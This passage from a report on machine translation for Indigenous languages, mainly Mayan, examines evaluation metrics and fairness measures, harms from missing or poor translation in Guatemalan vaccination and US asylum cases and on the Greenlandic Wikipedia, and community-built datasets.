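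The corrected score depends on the accuracy of the language identifier. *GlotLID* warns that tests of language identifiers can mislead because real text often differs from test text. If GlotLID misidentifies good K'iche' as Achi, a close relative, or gives low confidence to a sentence full of Spanish loanwords, the correction will lower the score of a good translation. Such errors are more likely for small languages with close relatives, so the correction could add to the measured inequality.

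### Scores built for Indigenous languages

In 2025 the AmericasNLP competitions added a task in which teams developed metrics for scoring translations from Spanish into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl. The organisers said they added it because many of these languages have long, many-part words and lack standard spelling. De Gibert and colleagues describe the task as the first of its kind.

*FUSE* (Raja and Vats, 2025) won with the highest average correlation between its scores and the human annotations. It combined several measures of similarity and set the weight of each using ridge regression and gradient boosting, two standard methods of fitting predictions to data. The organisers used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, so the results are not comparable with Meta's rank correlations.

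Checking how well a score matches human judgment requires human ratings for every language. Among the Mayan languages, Met-BOUQuET has ratings only for Tzotzil, so researchers cannot use it to check scores against the judgment of K'iche' speakers. Where judges are available, a weak score can still help pick finalists for them to assess, as Bui and colleagues did with chrF++ in 2026.

Comparing languages with one another is harder still. The chrF++ and BLEU scores that Yahan and Islam report for a single system in 2025 put the languages in different orders:

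| Translation from Spanish into | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Wixarika | 11.1 | 26.8 |
| Awajun | 7.8 | 35.2 |
| Bribri | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| Quechua | 3.1 | 31.0 |

Quechua ranks last of the four languages by BLEU but second by chrF++. *Omnilingual MT* notes in a footnote that automatic scores are generally not intended for comparing different target languages. Every fairness measure below depends on such comparisons.

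### Four measures of fairness

A single figure for how fairly a system treats its languages depends on whose benefit counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, use a weighted average:

M = Σ wₗ uₗ, with wₗ = nₗ^τ / Σ nₖ^τ

Here uₗ is the system's usefulness in language l, nₗ is the number of speakers, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The sum in the denominator runs over all languages, so the weights add up to 1.

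With τ = 1, M is the average over speakers, which follows the utilitarian idea that everyone's benefit counts equally. With τ = 0, M is the plain average over languages, which treats each language as valuable in itself, however many people speak it.

The choice of weighting matters a great deal for Mayan languages. Suppose a system scores 10 on both K'iche', which has 1,054,818 first-language speakers, and Itza', which has 406, and its developers can raise either Itza' to 60 or K'iche' to 11. Improving Itza' would raise the average over the two languages by 25 points, and improving K'iche' would raise it by half a point. If the average is taken over speakers instead, improving Itza' adds 0.02 points and improving K'iche' adds almost exactly 1. A company that used the average over speakers would have little reason to work on Itza', while one that used the average over languages would count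 one Itza' speaker as much as about 2,600 K'iche' speakers. Setting τ to 0.5 reduces that ratio to about 51.

Neither version accounts for need, which is greater for K'iche' speakers who know no Spanish than for Friulian speakers, who can use Italian. The average over speakers would be fairer if it counted only people who cannot use a better-served language, but few countries collect these numbers.

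The worst-off measure looks only at the bottom:

W = min uₗ

One way to measure unequal translation quality is by the score of the worst-served language or group of languages. This applies the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a society should judge inequalities by how they affect its least advantaged members. A weakness of this measure is that a single language no system can handle determines the result, however well the others are translated.

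Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2023), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, borrow the Gini coefficient from the study of incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2L²ū)

L is the number of languages and ū is their average score. G is 0 when all languages have the same score, and it rises towards 1 as the scores concentrate in a few. Using G assumes that equality matters in itself. The standard objection is that G also improves when a system gets worse for the best-served languages without getting better for any others.

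### A worked example

*Omnilingual MT* gives average chrF++ scores for translation from English on BOUQuET, grouped by how much parallel text is available for each language. The table includes Meta's 2026 model with 8 billion parameters, its 2022 model, and two general language models.

| Model | High | Mid | Low | Extremely low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
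| NLLB-200 | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 26.0 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The measures give mixed results for Meta's two models. Averaging over speakers requires the number of speakers in each group, which the team does not publish. For illustration, the table assumes the groups have 60%, 30%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of all speakers.

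| Measure | OMT-LLaMA | NLLB-200 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 32.8 | 31.3 | OMT-LLaMA |
| Plain average of the five groups | 33.7 | 33.0 | OMT-LLaMA |
| Average over speakers | 53.0 | 54.1 | NLLB-200 |
| Worst-off group | 12.6 | 13.2 | NLLB-200 |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.29 | 0.31 | OMT-LLaMA |

The published averages differ from the unweighted ones because the groups contain different numbers of languages. Weighting each group by its number of varieties in the current benchmark gives 31.6 and 30.2, which also do not match the published averages, so the team probably used a slightly different set of languages.

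NLLB-200 scores higher than OMT-LLaMA when languages are weighted by number of speakers, because it translates the most widely spoken languages better. This result depends on the assumed speaker shares, and OMT-LLaMA would score higher if the low-resource group had more than about a fifth of all speakers.

NLLB-200's win for the worst-off group means very little. At a chrF++ of about 12, most of the matches are probably stray letters, punctuation, numbers and names that look the same in both languages. Random strings reached similar chrF scores in the 2021 AmericasNLP competition. All 16 models in Meta's comparison score between 8.2 and 14.3 for this group, and the highest score is from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a general model not specially trained for translation. A gap of 0.6 between two models at this level may come from differences in punctuation or output length.

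The way Meta's team prompted NLLB-200 is another reason to doubt the scores. The model can write only in the languages on its list, so for other languages the team asked for a related one or, if there was none, one spoken nearby. NLLB-200 has no Mayan language, so a test on K'iche' must have used a language from elsewhere in the region. The score then measures how many letters that language happens to share with K'iche'. The team made the same substitutions for Google's MADLAD-400. These scores should be left out of any measure of the worst-off group.

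The two models differ most in the low-resource group, where OMT-LLaMA leads by 6.2 points. That group probably includes K'iche', Q'eqchi', Mam and Kaqchikel. None of the summary measures shows this gain clearly, so a developer or a ministry of education would learn more from the individual scores.

### Does a larger model close the gap?

OMT-LLaMA was built from Llama 3, so the two 8-billion-parameter models in the table show the effect of training on more languages without increasing model size. The score for low-resource languages rose from 13.1 to 30.8, and scores for all other groups also rose. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.39 to 0.29. GPT-OSS, which has 15 times as many parameters but no special training in translation, has a coefficient of 0.31. For these languages, training data mattered more than size. The comparison does not include the leading commercial models, which are much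 larger and newer.

Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent*, studied model size more directly. They tested open general models with between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters in 24 translation directions, mostly to and from English. The languages included Gujarati, Kazakh and Bangla but no Indigenous language of the Americas. They compared translation within a language subfamily, such as between English and German, with translation between more distant languages.

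| Model size | Close languages, BLEU | Distant languages, BLEU | Gap in points | Gap as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 7 to 30 billion | 21.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 29% |
| More than 30 billion | 29.1 | 25.1 | 4.0 | 14% |

Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as models get larger, citing a fall from 6.0 to 4.0 points. But the smallest models had a gap of only 4.2 points, so the largest are hardly more equal in absolute terms. As a share of the score, however, the gap fell by almost two thirds. A proportional measure such as the Gini coefficient would therefore show much more progress than a measure of absolute differences. Which measure is right depends on whether speakers care more about how much worse their translations are than other people's or about whether the translations have become usable. For English into Turkish,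 even the best models had BLEU scores near zero.

The same researchers also counted biased translations, meaning those that add or remove terms connected with gender, religion, race or culture, and found more for less-represented languages, including Gujarati and Kazakh. Their program flags a translation if such a term appears on only one side and the translation is not very similar to the reference. A translation that is simply wrong can easily meet both conditions, so part of the apparent bias may be poor quality counted a second time.

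### Languages without a score

All of these measures cover only the languages that someone chose to test, so leaving languages out can improve the scores. If Meta dropped the zero-resource group from the worked example, OMT-LLaMA's plain average would rise from 33.7 to 39.0, its worst-off score would rise from 12.6 to 18.8, and its Gini coefficient would improve from 0.29 to 0.23, even though no speaker would get a better translation.

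AmericasNLP scores each skipped language as zero, so a team cannot raise its average by leaving languages out. In 2025 Yahan and Islam skipped Chatino and Rarámuri when translating from Spanish, and averaged 17.9. Their average over the 11 languages they attempted would have been 21.2, close to the leading team's 22.0 for all 13. The rule also has a perverse side effect, since a team can score higher by submitting random letters than by skipping a language its system cannot translate.

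A score of zero also describes exclusion poorly, because exclusion harms a speaker who reads Spanish well far less than one who does not. Ixil, Achi and Itza' have no BOUQuET version, so they have no score for everyday text at all. A score also cannot show whether a company overlooked a language or its speakers did not want to take part.

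## Harm from missing and bad translation: health services, immigration and Wikipedia

The harm from a missing or bad translation depends on what the person needed it for and what alternatives they had. A K'iche' speaker who reads Spanish loses little when a news site has no K'iche' version, but someone who speaks only K'iche' may miss a vaccination or lose an asylum case. The cases below come from Guatemala's vaccination campaign, the US immigration system and the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which is the clearest example of what can happen when people who do not speak a small language publish in it with translation software.

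### Guatemala's vaccination website

Guatemala began vaccinating against Covid-19 in late February 2021, and most people had to book through a government website that existed only in Spanish. About one and a half million Guatemalans, including children, speak only a Mayan language and could not have used the site without help.

Lack of internet access was an obstacle as well as language. Hernández, in *COVID-19 Vaccine Access in Guatemala*, an article for the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, reports that only 29% of the population had internet access. Older people who spoke Spanish as a second language also struggled to enter their details. One family in the city of Quetzaltenango got vaccinated without using the website. They read on social media that people over 40 could get a dose that day by showing an identity card, and they had it within an hour. A family in a village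 without internet would probably not have heard about this.

Most of the early doses went to people the website suited. According to a study cited in a KRWG radio report, most people who got an injection in the first four months lived in urban areas, had a university education and did not identify as Indigenous. Hernández's regional figures are less clear. By 21 June 2021, Totonicapán and Sololá, where 97% of people are Indigenous, had received far fewer doses than Guatemala City. But Quetzaltenango, where by her count 65% of people are Indigenous, had received 8.8% of all doses with only about 5% of the country's population. Living near a city seems to have mattered at least as much as being Indigenous.

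Vaccines were also scarce. Guatemala had fully vaccinated just 0.2% of its population when Devex published *Why Guatemala's COVID-19 vaccination campaign is so slow*, which attributes the slow pace to export limits in India and a Guatemalan law that prevented direct purchases until January 2021. Some people refused the vaccine when it arrived. A nurse in Nebaj, in the Ixil region, told Hernández that people thought the government had paid health workers to kill them. The army had destroyed about 90% of Ixil villages in the 1980s. Skinner et al. (2023) list language as one of five barriers to vaccination that earlier research found among Indigenous populations, alongside fear of side effects, unequal health care, misinformation and supply.

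These causes are hard to separate. Community monitors told Global Citizen that the lack of information in local languages was itself damaging trust in health services. Comparing monolingual and bilingual residents of the same towns could isolate the effect of language, but nobody seems to have done this. The website clearly excluded people, but it is unknown how many of them went unvaccinated because of it.

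The health ministry later translated a vaccination guide into Mayan languages, and broadcasters carried radio spots in several of them, according to PAHO, the regional health agency. By then 34.1% of the population had received two doses, against a target of 70% for mid-2022. But Lou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the website still had no version in any Mayan language. No later report of one seems to exist.

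Guatemala could have fixed this without translation software, because a booking form contains a limited number of fixed phrases and the state already funds an academy that could have translated and recorded them in all 22 languages. The website was typical of the health service. Webb and Cuj (2020) report in *Public Health Messaging in Mayan Languages* that public clinics rarely offer interpreting even for the most widely spoken Mayan languages. Guatemalan law guarantees care in these languages, but Riemland reports in *Translation and technocracy in development* that the authorities do not enforce it.

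### Mayan speakers in US immigration cases

Guatemalans who flee to the United States can face a similar problem with more at stake. Asylum protects people who would face persecution at home, and often the only evidence is the applicant's own account. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) follows Victor Garcia Garcia, a K'iche' speaker whom a militia had beaten and attacked with a knife. At his hearing in 2007, the only interpreter spoke Spanish. Garcia Garcia did not ask for asylum, and the judge ordered him deported. After more abuse in Guatemala, he returned in 2015 and, with K'iche' interpreters, won the right to stay, but under a weaker protection because his earlier deportation ruled out asylum. A federal appeals court wrote that he would apparently have won asylum the first time if he had applied.

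Becker also compares how often asylum seekers lost in immigration court, by recorded language.

| Language | Lost, 2000 to mid-2025 | Lost, fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 87% | 73% |
| Q'anjob'al | 86% | 79% |
| K'iche' | 83% | 75% |
| Spanish | 74% | 59% |
| Mam | 50% | not given |
| All applicants | 58% | 48% |

Missing or poor interpreting probably explains part of the gap, but the Mam figure shows that other factors matter a great deal. Many Mam speakers live around Oakland and have their cases heard in San Francisco, where judges refused 19% of applicants in 2023. If the choice of court can lower the refusal rate for Mam speakers below the national average, courts and lawyers could also account for some of the refusals among K'iche' speakers. Spanish speakers also come from many countries, and their claims differ. A fairer comparison would be between Guatemalans in the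 same court who speak Spanish and those who speak a Mayan language. However, the true gap could also be larger than the recorded one. Becker estimates that the courts miss 58% of cases filed by Indigenous-language speakers, mostly by recording them as Spanish speakers.

The shortage of interpreters is better documented. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported meeting fewer than half of the requests for Indigenous-language services in fiscal year 2019. It met none of the 47 requests for Garifuna, a language of Central America's Atlantic coast. Many people never requested these services. Becker estimates that ICE detained 36,000 people that year who spoke only an Indigenous language, but it recorded 1,600 requests. Her estimate is rough because it assumes that people who do not speak Spanish migrate as often as their compatriots who do.

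*Anyone speak K'iche' or Mam?*, a 2019 New York Times story published by WRAL, describes a Q'anjob'al speaker in San Diego who waited more than a year for a hearing because no interpreter was available. Human interpreters can also make mistakes. In a criminal case, an Ixil interpreter who was supposed to ask the defendant whether he was competent to stand trial told him to "pray to God" instead.

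In one of Becker's examples, a woman described an injury twice in Mam, using the same word both times. One interpreter translated it as "heel" and another, who spoke a different variety, as "ankle". The judge decided that her story was inconsistent and ordered her removal to Guatemala, where her former partner was a danger to her. Becker heard this account from a language professional interviewed anonymously, so outsiders cannot check it against the court record.

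Language help has become scarcer since 2025. The Trump administration revoked the order that had required federal agencies to plan for people who do not speak English, although NILC's *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights Law* (2025) argues that the underlying legal duties remain. According to Little's *The Constitution promises an interpreter for fair trials*, ICE arrested two Mam-speaking farmworkers in Oregon in October 2025 who signed papers they did not understand. One of them said in a sworn declaration that he had told an officer he spoke Mam but still got no interpreter. The Copper Courier (2026) reported that ICE had held Olga Perez, a Mam interpreter, since November. The community centre that relied on her had since received more than a dozen calls from Indigenous families with whom its staff could not communicate.

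### Machine translation in asylum cases

People turn to translation software when no interpreter is available. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes cases where machine translation was used instead of human translators, although the Department of Homeland Security has said it provides them.

In the best-known error, a Spanish-speaking woman fleeing her abusive father called him *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but is also a colloquial way to say "my father". The app's translation was "boss", and the authorities denied her application, according to Futurism. In another case, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that lawyers missed a crucial detail of a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. In the same article, a translator estimated that machine translation had caused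 problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on.

All three accounts come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators whose founder, Ariel Koren, used to work for Google Translate. The network sees the cases that go wrong and has an interest in showing that people translate better. One translator's 40% figure can't be taken as the rate for asylum cases in general. The *mi jefe* error is still easy to believe, since Spanish is among the best-served languages and the app failed on a common family word.

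No published case seems to involve software translating a Mayan language. Google Translate offered no Mayan languages until June 2024, so a Mayan speaker without an interpreter was more likely to be struggling in Spanish, with or without an app. An officer can now select Q'eqchi' or Mam. In tests on everyday sentences, the models Lou and colleagues trained in 2024 translated Mam too poorly for testimony. Google's service may be better, but nobody has published a test of it. A model may also translate the same word differently in two sentences, which could repeat the heel-and-ankle mistake with no interpreter to explain it.

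When asked about asylum cases, a Google spokesperson told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that each of the 133 languages Google then supported "meets a high standard for translation quality". Google researchers Caswell and Bapna had warned in 2022 that translation quality for the newest of those languages lagged far behind that of the well-served ones. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher, told Context that errors survive because a person who speaks only one language cannot check the translation. The officer handling the case usually can't check it either.

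Translation software is less dangerous when its users know that it is rough and can check its output another way. *Lost in translation at the border*, from the University of Southern California, describes a K'iche' system that the university's researchers have worked on for legal-aid groups that have no interpreter. A lawyer could use it to find out whether a new client's problem is a deportation order or a lost document, and then look for an interpreter. But the system handled only text, according to MultiLingual's *Developing machine translation to help Indigenous refugees navigate immigration courts*, and most people who need it would have to speak.

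### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, an official language in Greenland, but only one or two Greenlanders seem to have written for its Wikipedia over two decades. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) quotes MIT Technology Review's account of Kenneth Wehr, a German student of the language who took over the edition and began by deleting almost everything. Non-speakers had filled it using translation software. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, the articles contained grammatical errors and meaningless words, many looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it, and one gave Canada's population as 41.

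Wikipedia's volunteer language committee decided in 2025 to close the Greenlandic edition. The reasons given for closure were the risk of harm to the language, the lack of genuine users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Any remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, where volunteers prepare new editions.

Such text can also end up in the training data of the models that produced it. Language identification software labels the articles as Greenlandic because their letter sequences look right. Filters like those of MADLAD-400 then keep the long, tidy paragraphs but may discard a real conversation that switches into Danish. An auditor who does not speak Greenlandic will not notice the problem.

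If the web holds 20,000 genuine sentences in a language and 10,000 machine-made ones from Wikipedia, a third of the text is bad. If the filters then remove half of the genuine sentences and none of the machine-made ones, the bad share rises to half. In English, the same 10,000 sentences would be a negligible share of the billions available.

Back-translation also uses machine-made text, but the rough sentences are the Spanish input, and the model learns to write genuine K'iche'. A model trained on a bad Wikipedia learns to write the small language from faulty sentences.

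Each step in this loop is plausible, but its effect has not been measured. Nobody seems to have trained a Greenlandic model with and without the Wikipedia text, and companies do not report how much of their data in small languages was produced by software. The damage to the written record is clear without such an experiment, because for years anyone looking up Greenlandic online could find an encyclopedia full of sentences that no speaker would write.

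### When one remedy creates another harm

The vaccination website and the Greenlandic Wikipedia call for opposite remedies, because Mayan speakers needed the state to provide more information in their languages, while Greenlandic speakers needed less software-generated text in theirs.

| Harm | Cause | Usual remedy | How the remedy can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing access to a service | Exclusion | Add the language | Untested output gives people wrong information |
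| Relying on a wrong translation | Poor inclusion | Withdraw the language or require a human check | People without an interpreter lose the only help they had |
| Degrading the written record | Poor inclusion | Delete the text or close the site | Speakers lose a place to write |
| Signalling that a language does not count | Either | Add the language visibly | Speakers cannot use the token version |

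Adding a language to a translation tool badly can leave its speakers worse off than leaving it out, particularly in a court or a clinic, because everybody can see when a language is missing. A clerk who finds no Mam in the menu knows that she needs an interpreter, but if Mam is listed and the output is wrong, she may never look for one. For a message between relatives, where either person can ask again, a rough translation is usually better than none.

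Closing a bad Wikipedia may also make its language easier for the next developer to overlook, since Meta searched the list of Wikipedia editions when it chose the languages for NLLB-200. The Incubator is a reasonable compromise because it gives speakers a place to keep writing without presenting the old articles as a finished encyclopedia.

The harm of signalling that a language does not matter is the hardest to pin down. US officials have used a poster on which detainees point to the sentence in their own language. Becker notes that it includes Welsh, Icelandic and Yiddish, each with at most three recorded asylum applicants in immigration court between 2000 and 2022, but omits Q'eqchi', which had nearly 2,500. A Q'eqchi' speaker could reasonably conclude that nobody expected speakers of her language. In March 2026, a United Nations report on water appeared in Kaqchikel, Q'anjob'al and K'iche'.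 MultiLingual's *Expanding Indigenous Interpreting at the U.N. With First‑Ever Mayan Language Pilot* presents this as a sign that the UN now regards speakers of these languages as a legitimate audience, although no interpreting service followed.

It is disputed whether such signals affect how people use their language. Discrimination led parents in Guatemala to stop passing on Mayan languages long before translation software existed. No study seems to show that leaving a language out of a translation menu adds to the pressure to abandon it, or that including it relieves that pressure.

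### Do speakers need it, and can they read it?

Most people with a Mayan mother tongue also speak another language, usually Spanish, so exclusion does less harm on average than the number of speakers suggests. But Lou and colleagues note that isolated communities often have many monolingual speakers and that men usually speak better Spanish than women. Becker attributes this difference to girls and women getting less schooling and less work outside the home. Most interpreters are men, so a woman who needs one may have to describe a rape or a violent husband to a man.

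People who speak some Spanish may still be unable to manage in it. Becker's interviewees describe people with enough "market Spanish" to follow along, who hide their difficulties because they expect the discrimination they knew at home or do not want to be a burden. In one asylum screening, a lawyer had the officer ask a client in Spanish what day it was, and the client answered something like "my brother". The Spanish interpreter had not reported that his answers made no sense. *Lost in Translation* (Pacheco, 2026) describes another Indigenous asylum seeker who was screened in Spanish, though she had only a limited understanding of it. Counting everyone who claims some Spanish as served would overlook both asylum seekers.

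Low literacy in these languages is a stronger objection to text translation. Becker cites estimates that 5% to 10% of K'iche' speakers and 1% to 5% of Mam speakers can read their language. Those who can have usually been to school, so they probably read Spanish too. A written K'iche' version of the vaccination website would therefore have been most useful to people who could already read the Spanish one. Becker calls a written translation nearly worthless to a monolingual asylum seeker, which is fair for a document handed to the person but less so for text that someone reads aloud.

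Spoken messages avoid the problem. Hernández recommends community radio, which reaches villages without electricity because people can afford battery-powered radios. Stanford Digital Medic's *Understanding and overcoming vaccine hesitancy among Indigenous populations* describes vaccine videos that its partners voiced and captioned in K'iche' and Kaqchikel. ICE adopted a recording that asks detainees to raise a hand when they hear their language, though some may be afraid to identify themselves in front of others.

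All these recordings carry a fixed message, which a person can translate once and check. A conversation is harder to automate because software has to recognise the speech, translate it and speak the result, and each stage passes its mistakes on to the next. Mistakes also accumulate when one human interpreter works from Mam into Spanish and another from Spanish into English. If each conveyed 95% of the details, the judge would hear about 90%.

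### Will software replace interpreters?

An interpreter in the San Francisco Bay Area costs about $250 an hour for an in-person meeting, according to Mission Local, while Google Translate is free. In Greenland, a news publisher offers subscribers its own AI translator. *How a Greenlandic publisher uses its own AI translator to boost subscriptions* reports that translators there are largely worried about losing work, but Egede, the publisher's representative, expects faster translation to bring them more. Neither side gives figures, and nobody seems to have measured how machine translation affects interpreters of Mayan languages.

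Becker's account of the US market gives some reason to side with the translators. Citing the researcher Sonya Rao, she argues that companies cause many of the shortages by refusing to pay market rates. Oswaldo Martín, a prominent Mam interpreter, tested one company by deliberately making serious mistakes in its exam, and it still offered him court work. A contractor that cares so little about accuracy would probably welcome free software. Lower pay would then discourage people from training as interpreters, leaving fewer people able to notice the software's errors.

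Some uses of machine translation would not take work from anyone. Riemland points out that Maya communities in Guatemala meet to share ways of resisting mines and palm oil plantations, but language differences make this harder. Developers also fail to translate key project documents for the people whose land is affected. A system that translated between Q'eqchi' and K'iche', or from Spanish into either language for someone to read aloud, could help with translation that now mostly goes undone.

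Even here, Riemland warns that communities could come to depend on outsiders to maintain the system, and that outsiders' software could distort what they say. Google's Q'eqchi' translation illustrates both dangers, since the company chose which variety of the language to use and can change or withdraw the service. Riemland says the communities themselves should decide whether the technology serves their purposes, and they can do so only if they have some control over it.

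## Community-built data and the right to refuse

Google did not report who, if anyone, advised it on Q'eqchi' before it added the language to Translate. Several smaller projects have instead worked with speakers from the start, signing agreements with Indigenous organisations, paying translators or using text that communities offered. Some of these projects give communities much more control than others. None has yet released a reliable Mayan translation system. Indigenous activists also ask whether a community wants its language in a model at all, a question these projects mostly skip.

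### FLORES+ Mayas

In 2025 the University of Alicante group that built the MayanV dictionary collection set out to translate Meta's FLORES+ test sentences into K'iche', Kaqchikel, Ixil, Mam, Q'anjob'al and Q'eqchi'. *FLORES+ Mayas* (Lou, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal agreement with the Proyecto Lingüístico Francisco Marroquín Foundation, an Indigenous organisation in Guatemala with a long record of documenting languages. The foundation supplies printed dictionaries, grammars and stories for the university to digitise, and puts the university in touch with translators. Google funds the project through its academic research awards.

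The method and pass mark are Meta's from 2022, but the translators work from Spanish and meet in Guatemala. Each team first lists the new words it will need, and these lists give the translators lasting influence. For example, the K'iche' team's term for a motor-racing pit stop will become the reference for scoring every K'iche' system.

The team planned to finish by the end of 2025 but seems not to have released the sentences yet. According to MultiLingual's *University of Alicante Partners With MasterWord to Bridge Q’anjob’al Maya Digital Divide*, translators had finished K'iche', Kaqchikel, Q'eqchi' and Mam by mid-2026, and these would join FLORES+ "soon". Q'anjob'al was due to start in July and take four months. The article does not mention Ixil. In May 2026 the project's GitHub page, Transducens' *FLORES+ Mayas*, listed no releases. This is only weak evidence that the sentences were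 unavailable, because GitHub's releases list covers only packaged downloads, and a team can keep finished files in the project's folders without packaging them.

MasterWord, a language-services company in Houston, pays the Q'anjob'al translators and reviewers through its foundation. The partners promise fair working conditions but have published no pay rates. For a similar project in three languages of Mozambique, *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) reports that translators earned at least the prevailing local rate and gave informed consent to the release of their work.

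The Alicante team chose a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone, including Google and Meta, use the test sentences if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The foundation therefore has a say only while the sentences are being written. This is reasonable for a test set, since the project succeeds only if many laboratories report their scores on it. It would be less reasonable for the 188,500 words of stories the team has digitised, because the storytellers may not have expected strangers to use them. In 2025 the team had not yet chosen a licence for the stories.

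### A Q'eqchi' model without scraped text

Chulzhanov, Eberhardt and Mukherjee (2026), in *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT*, tried to build a Q'eqchi' translator without taking any Q'eqchi' text from the web. They avoided it because of data sovereignty, a community's claim to decide how others collect and use data about it or in its language. They also avoided it for a practical reason, since fluent speakers who informally tried commercial translators found the output poor and archaic.

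The researchers started from dictionaries and glossaries, some compiled by volunteers and linguists of the Proyecto de preservación de las lenguas mayas, which describes itself as created by and for professionals in Mayan languages. Their program puts dictionary words into sentence patterns and produces each sentence in Q'eqchi', English and Spanish, such as "Their sister didn't float" and *Moko xpamamnak ta li anab'*. Hand-written rules handle verb forms and word order, since a Q'eqchi' sentence usually begins with the verb and ends with the subject. The program also uses common words more often than rare ones. The researchers had no large body of Q'eqchi' text in which to count words, so they assumed that each word is as frequent as its English or Spanish equivalent, whichever is more common. The program produced about 900,000 sentence pairs.

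The team used them to fine-tune mT5, a Google model that already knew English and Spanish. To save computation, they froze the model and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 2.3% of its size. At first, articles and other very common words dominated the training. The team therefore changed the penalty for each word piece to

loss = −(1 − p)² log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct piece. If p is already 0.9, the factor (1 − p)² is 0.01 and the piece hardly counts. If p is 0.2, the factor is 0.64, so training concentrates on what the model still gets wrong, such as rare verb endings.

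The model scored 42.02 on BLEU when tested on sentences from the same program, but 0.59 on a human-translated glossary. Its chrF on the glossary was 12.5, about what random letters can score. It translated the glossary's definition of perjury, the offence of wilfully lying in court, into English as "She gives the snake to sixteen old ladies."

Neither BLEU score is good evidence of how the model would handle a conversation. The higher one shows that it learned the program's patterns. Chulzhanov and colleagues take it as proof that the model acquired Q'eqchi' grammar, and cite an output with the correct word order that means roughly "the judge lent the people's clerk", but one sentence is weak evidence for that. The lower score is also hard to interpret, because the glossary consists of legal and medical terms that the training dictionaries lacked. Everyday sentences about food, family or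 work would have been a better test. The Alicante group's 2024 models, trained on about 2,000 human-written Q'eqchi' examples as well as religious text, did far better on everyday sentences, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

The no-scraping rule covers Q'eqchi' but not the web text from which mT5 learned its other languages. Community partners explicitly permitted machine learning with some of the dictionaries, while others were just publicly available. However, the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a Q'eqchi' organisation could use and change it without asking a company. The team now plans to have community volunteers correct the model's translations, which would supply the real sentences the model lacks.

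### Nheengatu and four languages of India

Researchers working on Nheengatu, which has 6,000 to 10,000 speakers in the Brazilian Amazon, had better material. In 2023, two of Brazil's highest judicial bodies published a Nheengatu translation of the federal Constitution that fifteen Indigenous translators had worked on for two years. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) matches it with the Portuguese original article by article. With dictionary examples, school books and transcribed conversations added, the total is 14,500 sentence pairs, of which only 23 are religious.

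They then fine-tuned NLLB-200 on this text. For translation into Nheengatu, their best system scored 32.8 on chrF++ for articles of the Constitution that it had not seen, 47.5 for conversation and 64.5 for sentences like those in the dictionaries. The last score falls to 62.1 without the test sentences that overlap with the training text. Portuguese left untranslated scores between 9 and 14. At one stage the team added 3,408 pairs, about a third of them from conversations, and the conversation score rose from 23.1 to 46.8 while the scores on written text stayed the same. This agrees with the Mayan evidence that a small amount of everyday text helps a lot, although the conversation test consists mostly of fragments of about four words.

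The researchers asked the Nheengatu Language Academy for its view and received no answer. They write that "silence is not treated as consent" and call their spellings and word list provisional, but they still published the models for non-commercial use. They handled copyright carefully. Brazilian law does not protect official texts such as the Constitution, the author of the main dictionary gave written permission, and where permission is pending they publish a program that extracts the text instead of the text itself. But copyright belongs to authors and publishers, so clearing it does not involve asking speakers.

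An earlier Nheengatu system from IBM's Brazilian laboratory has the opposite problem. IBM has published neither its text nor its models, so speakers cannot use or check them, whereas Carraro and colleagues' openness at least lets speakers do both.

A team at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi built AdiBhashaa, a collection of 20,000 sentence pairs each for Bhili, Mundari, Gondi and Santali (Singh and Kumar, 2025). Experienced teachers and language activists translated Hindi sentences from school materials, government information, news and health messages. A second group from the same communities, often students, checked every pair, and the discussions of disagreements also served as research training. Singh and Kumar report large gains from fine-tuning existing models on this text, and better translation out of the four languages than into them. They give no scores, so a reader cannot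 tell whether the output is usable. They also write that none of the starting models covered any of the four languages. This is wrong for Santali, which is on the NLLB-200 list.

| Project | Text | Pay | Terms | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ Mayas | About 2,000 test sentences per language | MasterWord's foundation pays for Q'anjob'al; nothing stated for the others | Open, including commercial use | None, since it is a test set |
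| Q'eqchi' | 900,000 generated pairs | Volunteers helped compile the word lists | Code and sentences public | BLEU 42.0 on generated text, 0.6 on a glossary |
| Nheengatu | 14,500 pairs | Nothing stated for translators; future raters will earn a fee | Models for non-commercial use | chrF++ from 32.8 to 64.5 |
| AdiBhashaa | 80,000 pairs | Nothing stated | Open | No figures |

Judging by these accounts, no community body holds the data in any of the four projects or decides who may use it. Singh and Kumar say that communities will help govern future applications, but don't explain how. Speakers translated and checked the data, and universities chose the languages, methods and licences.

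### What speakers said they want

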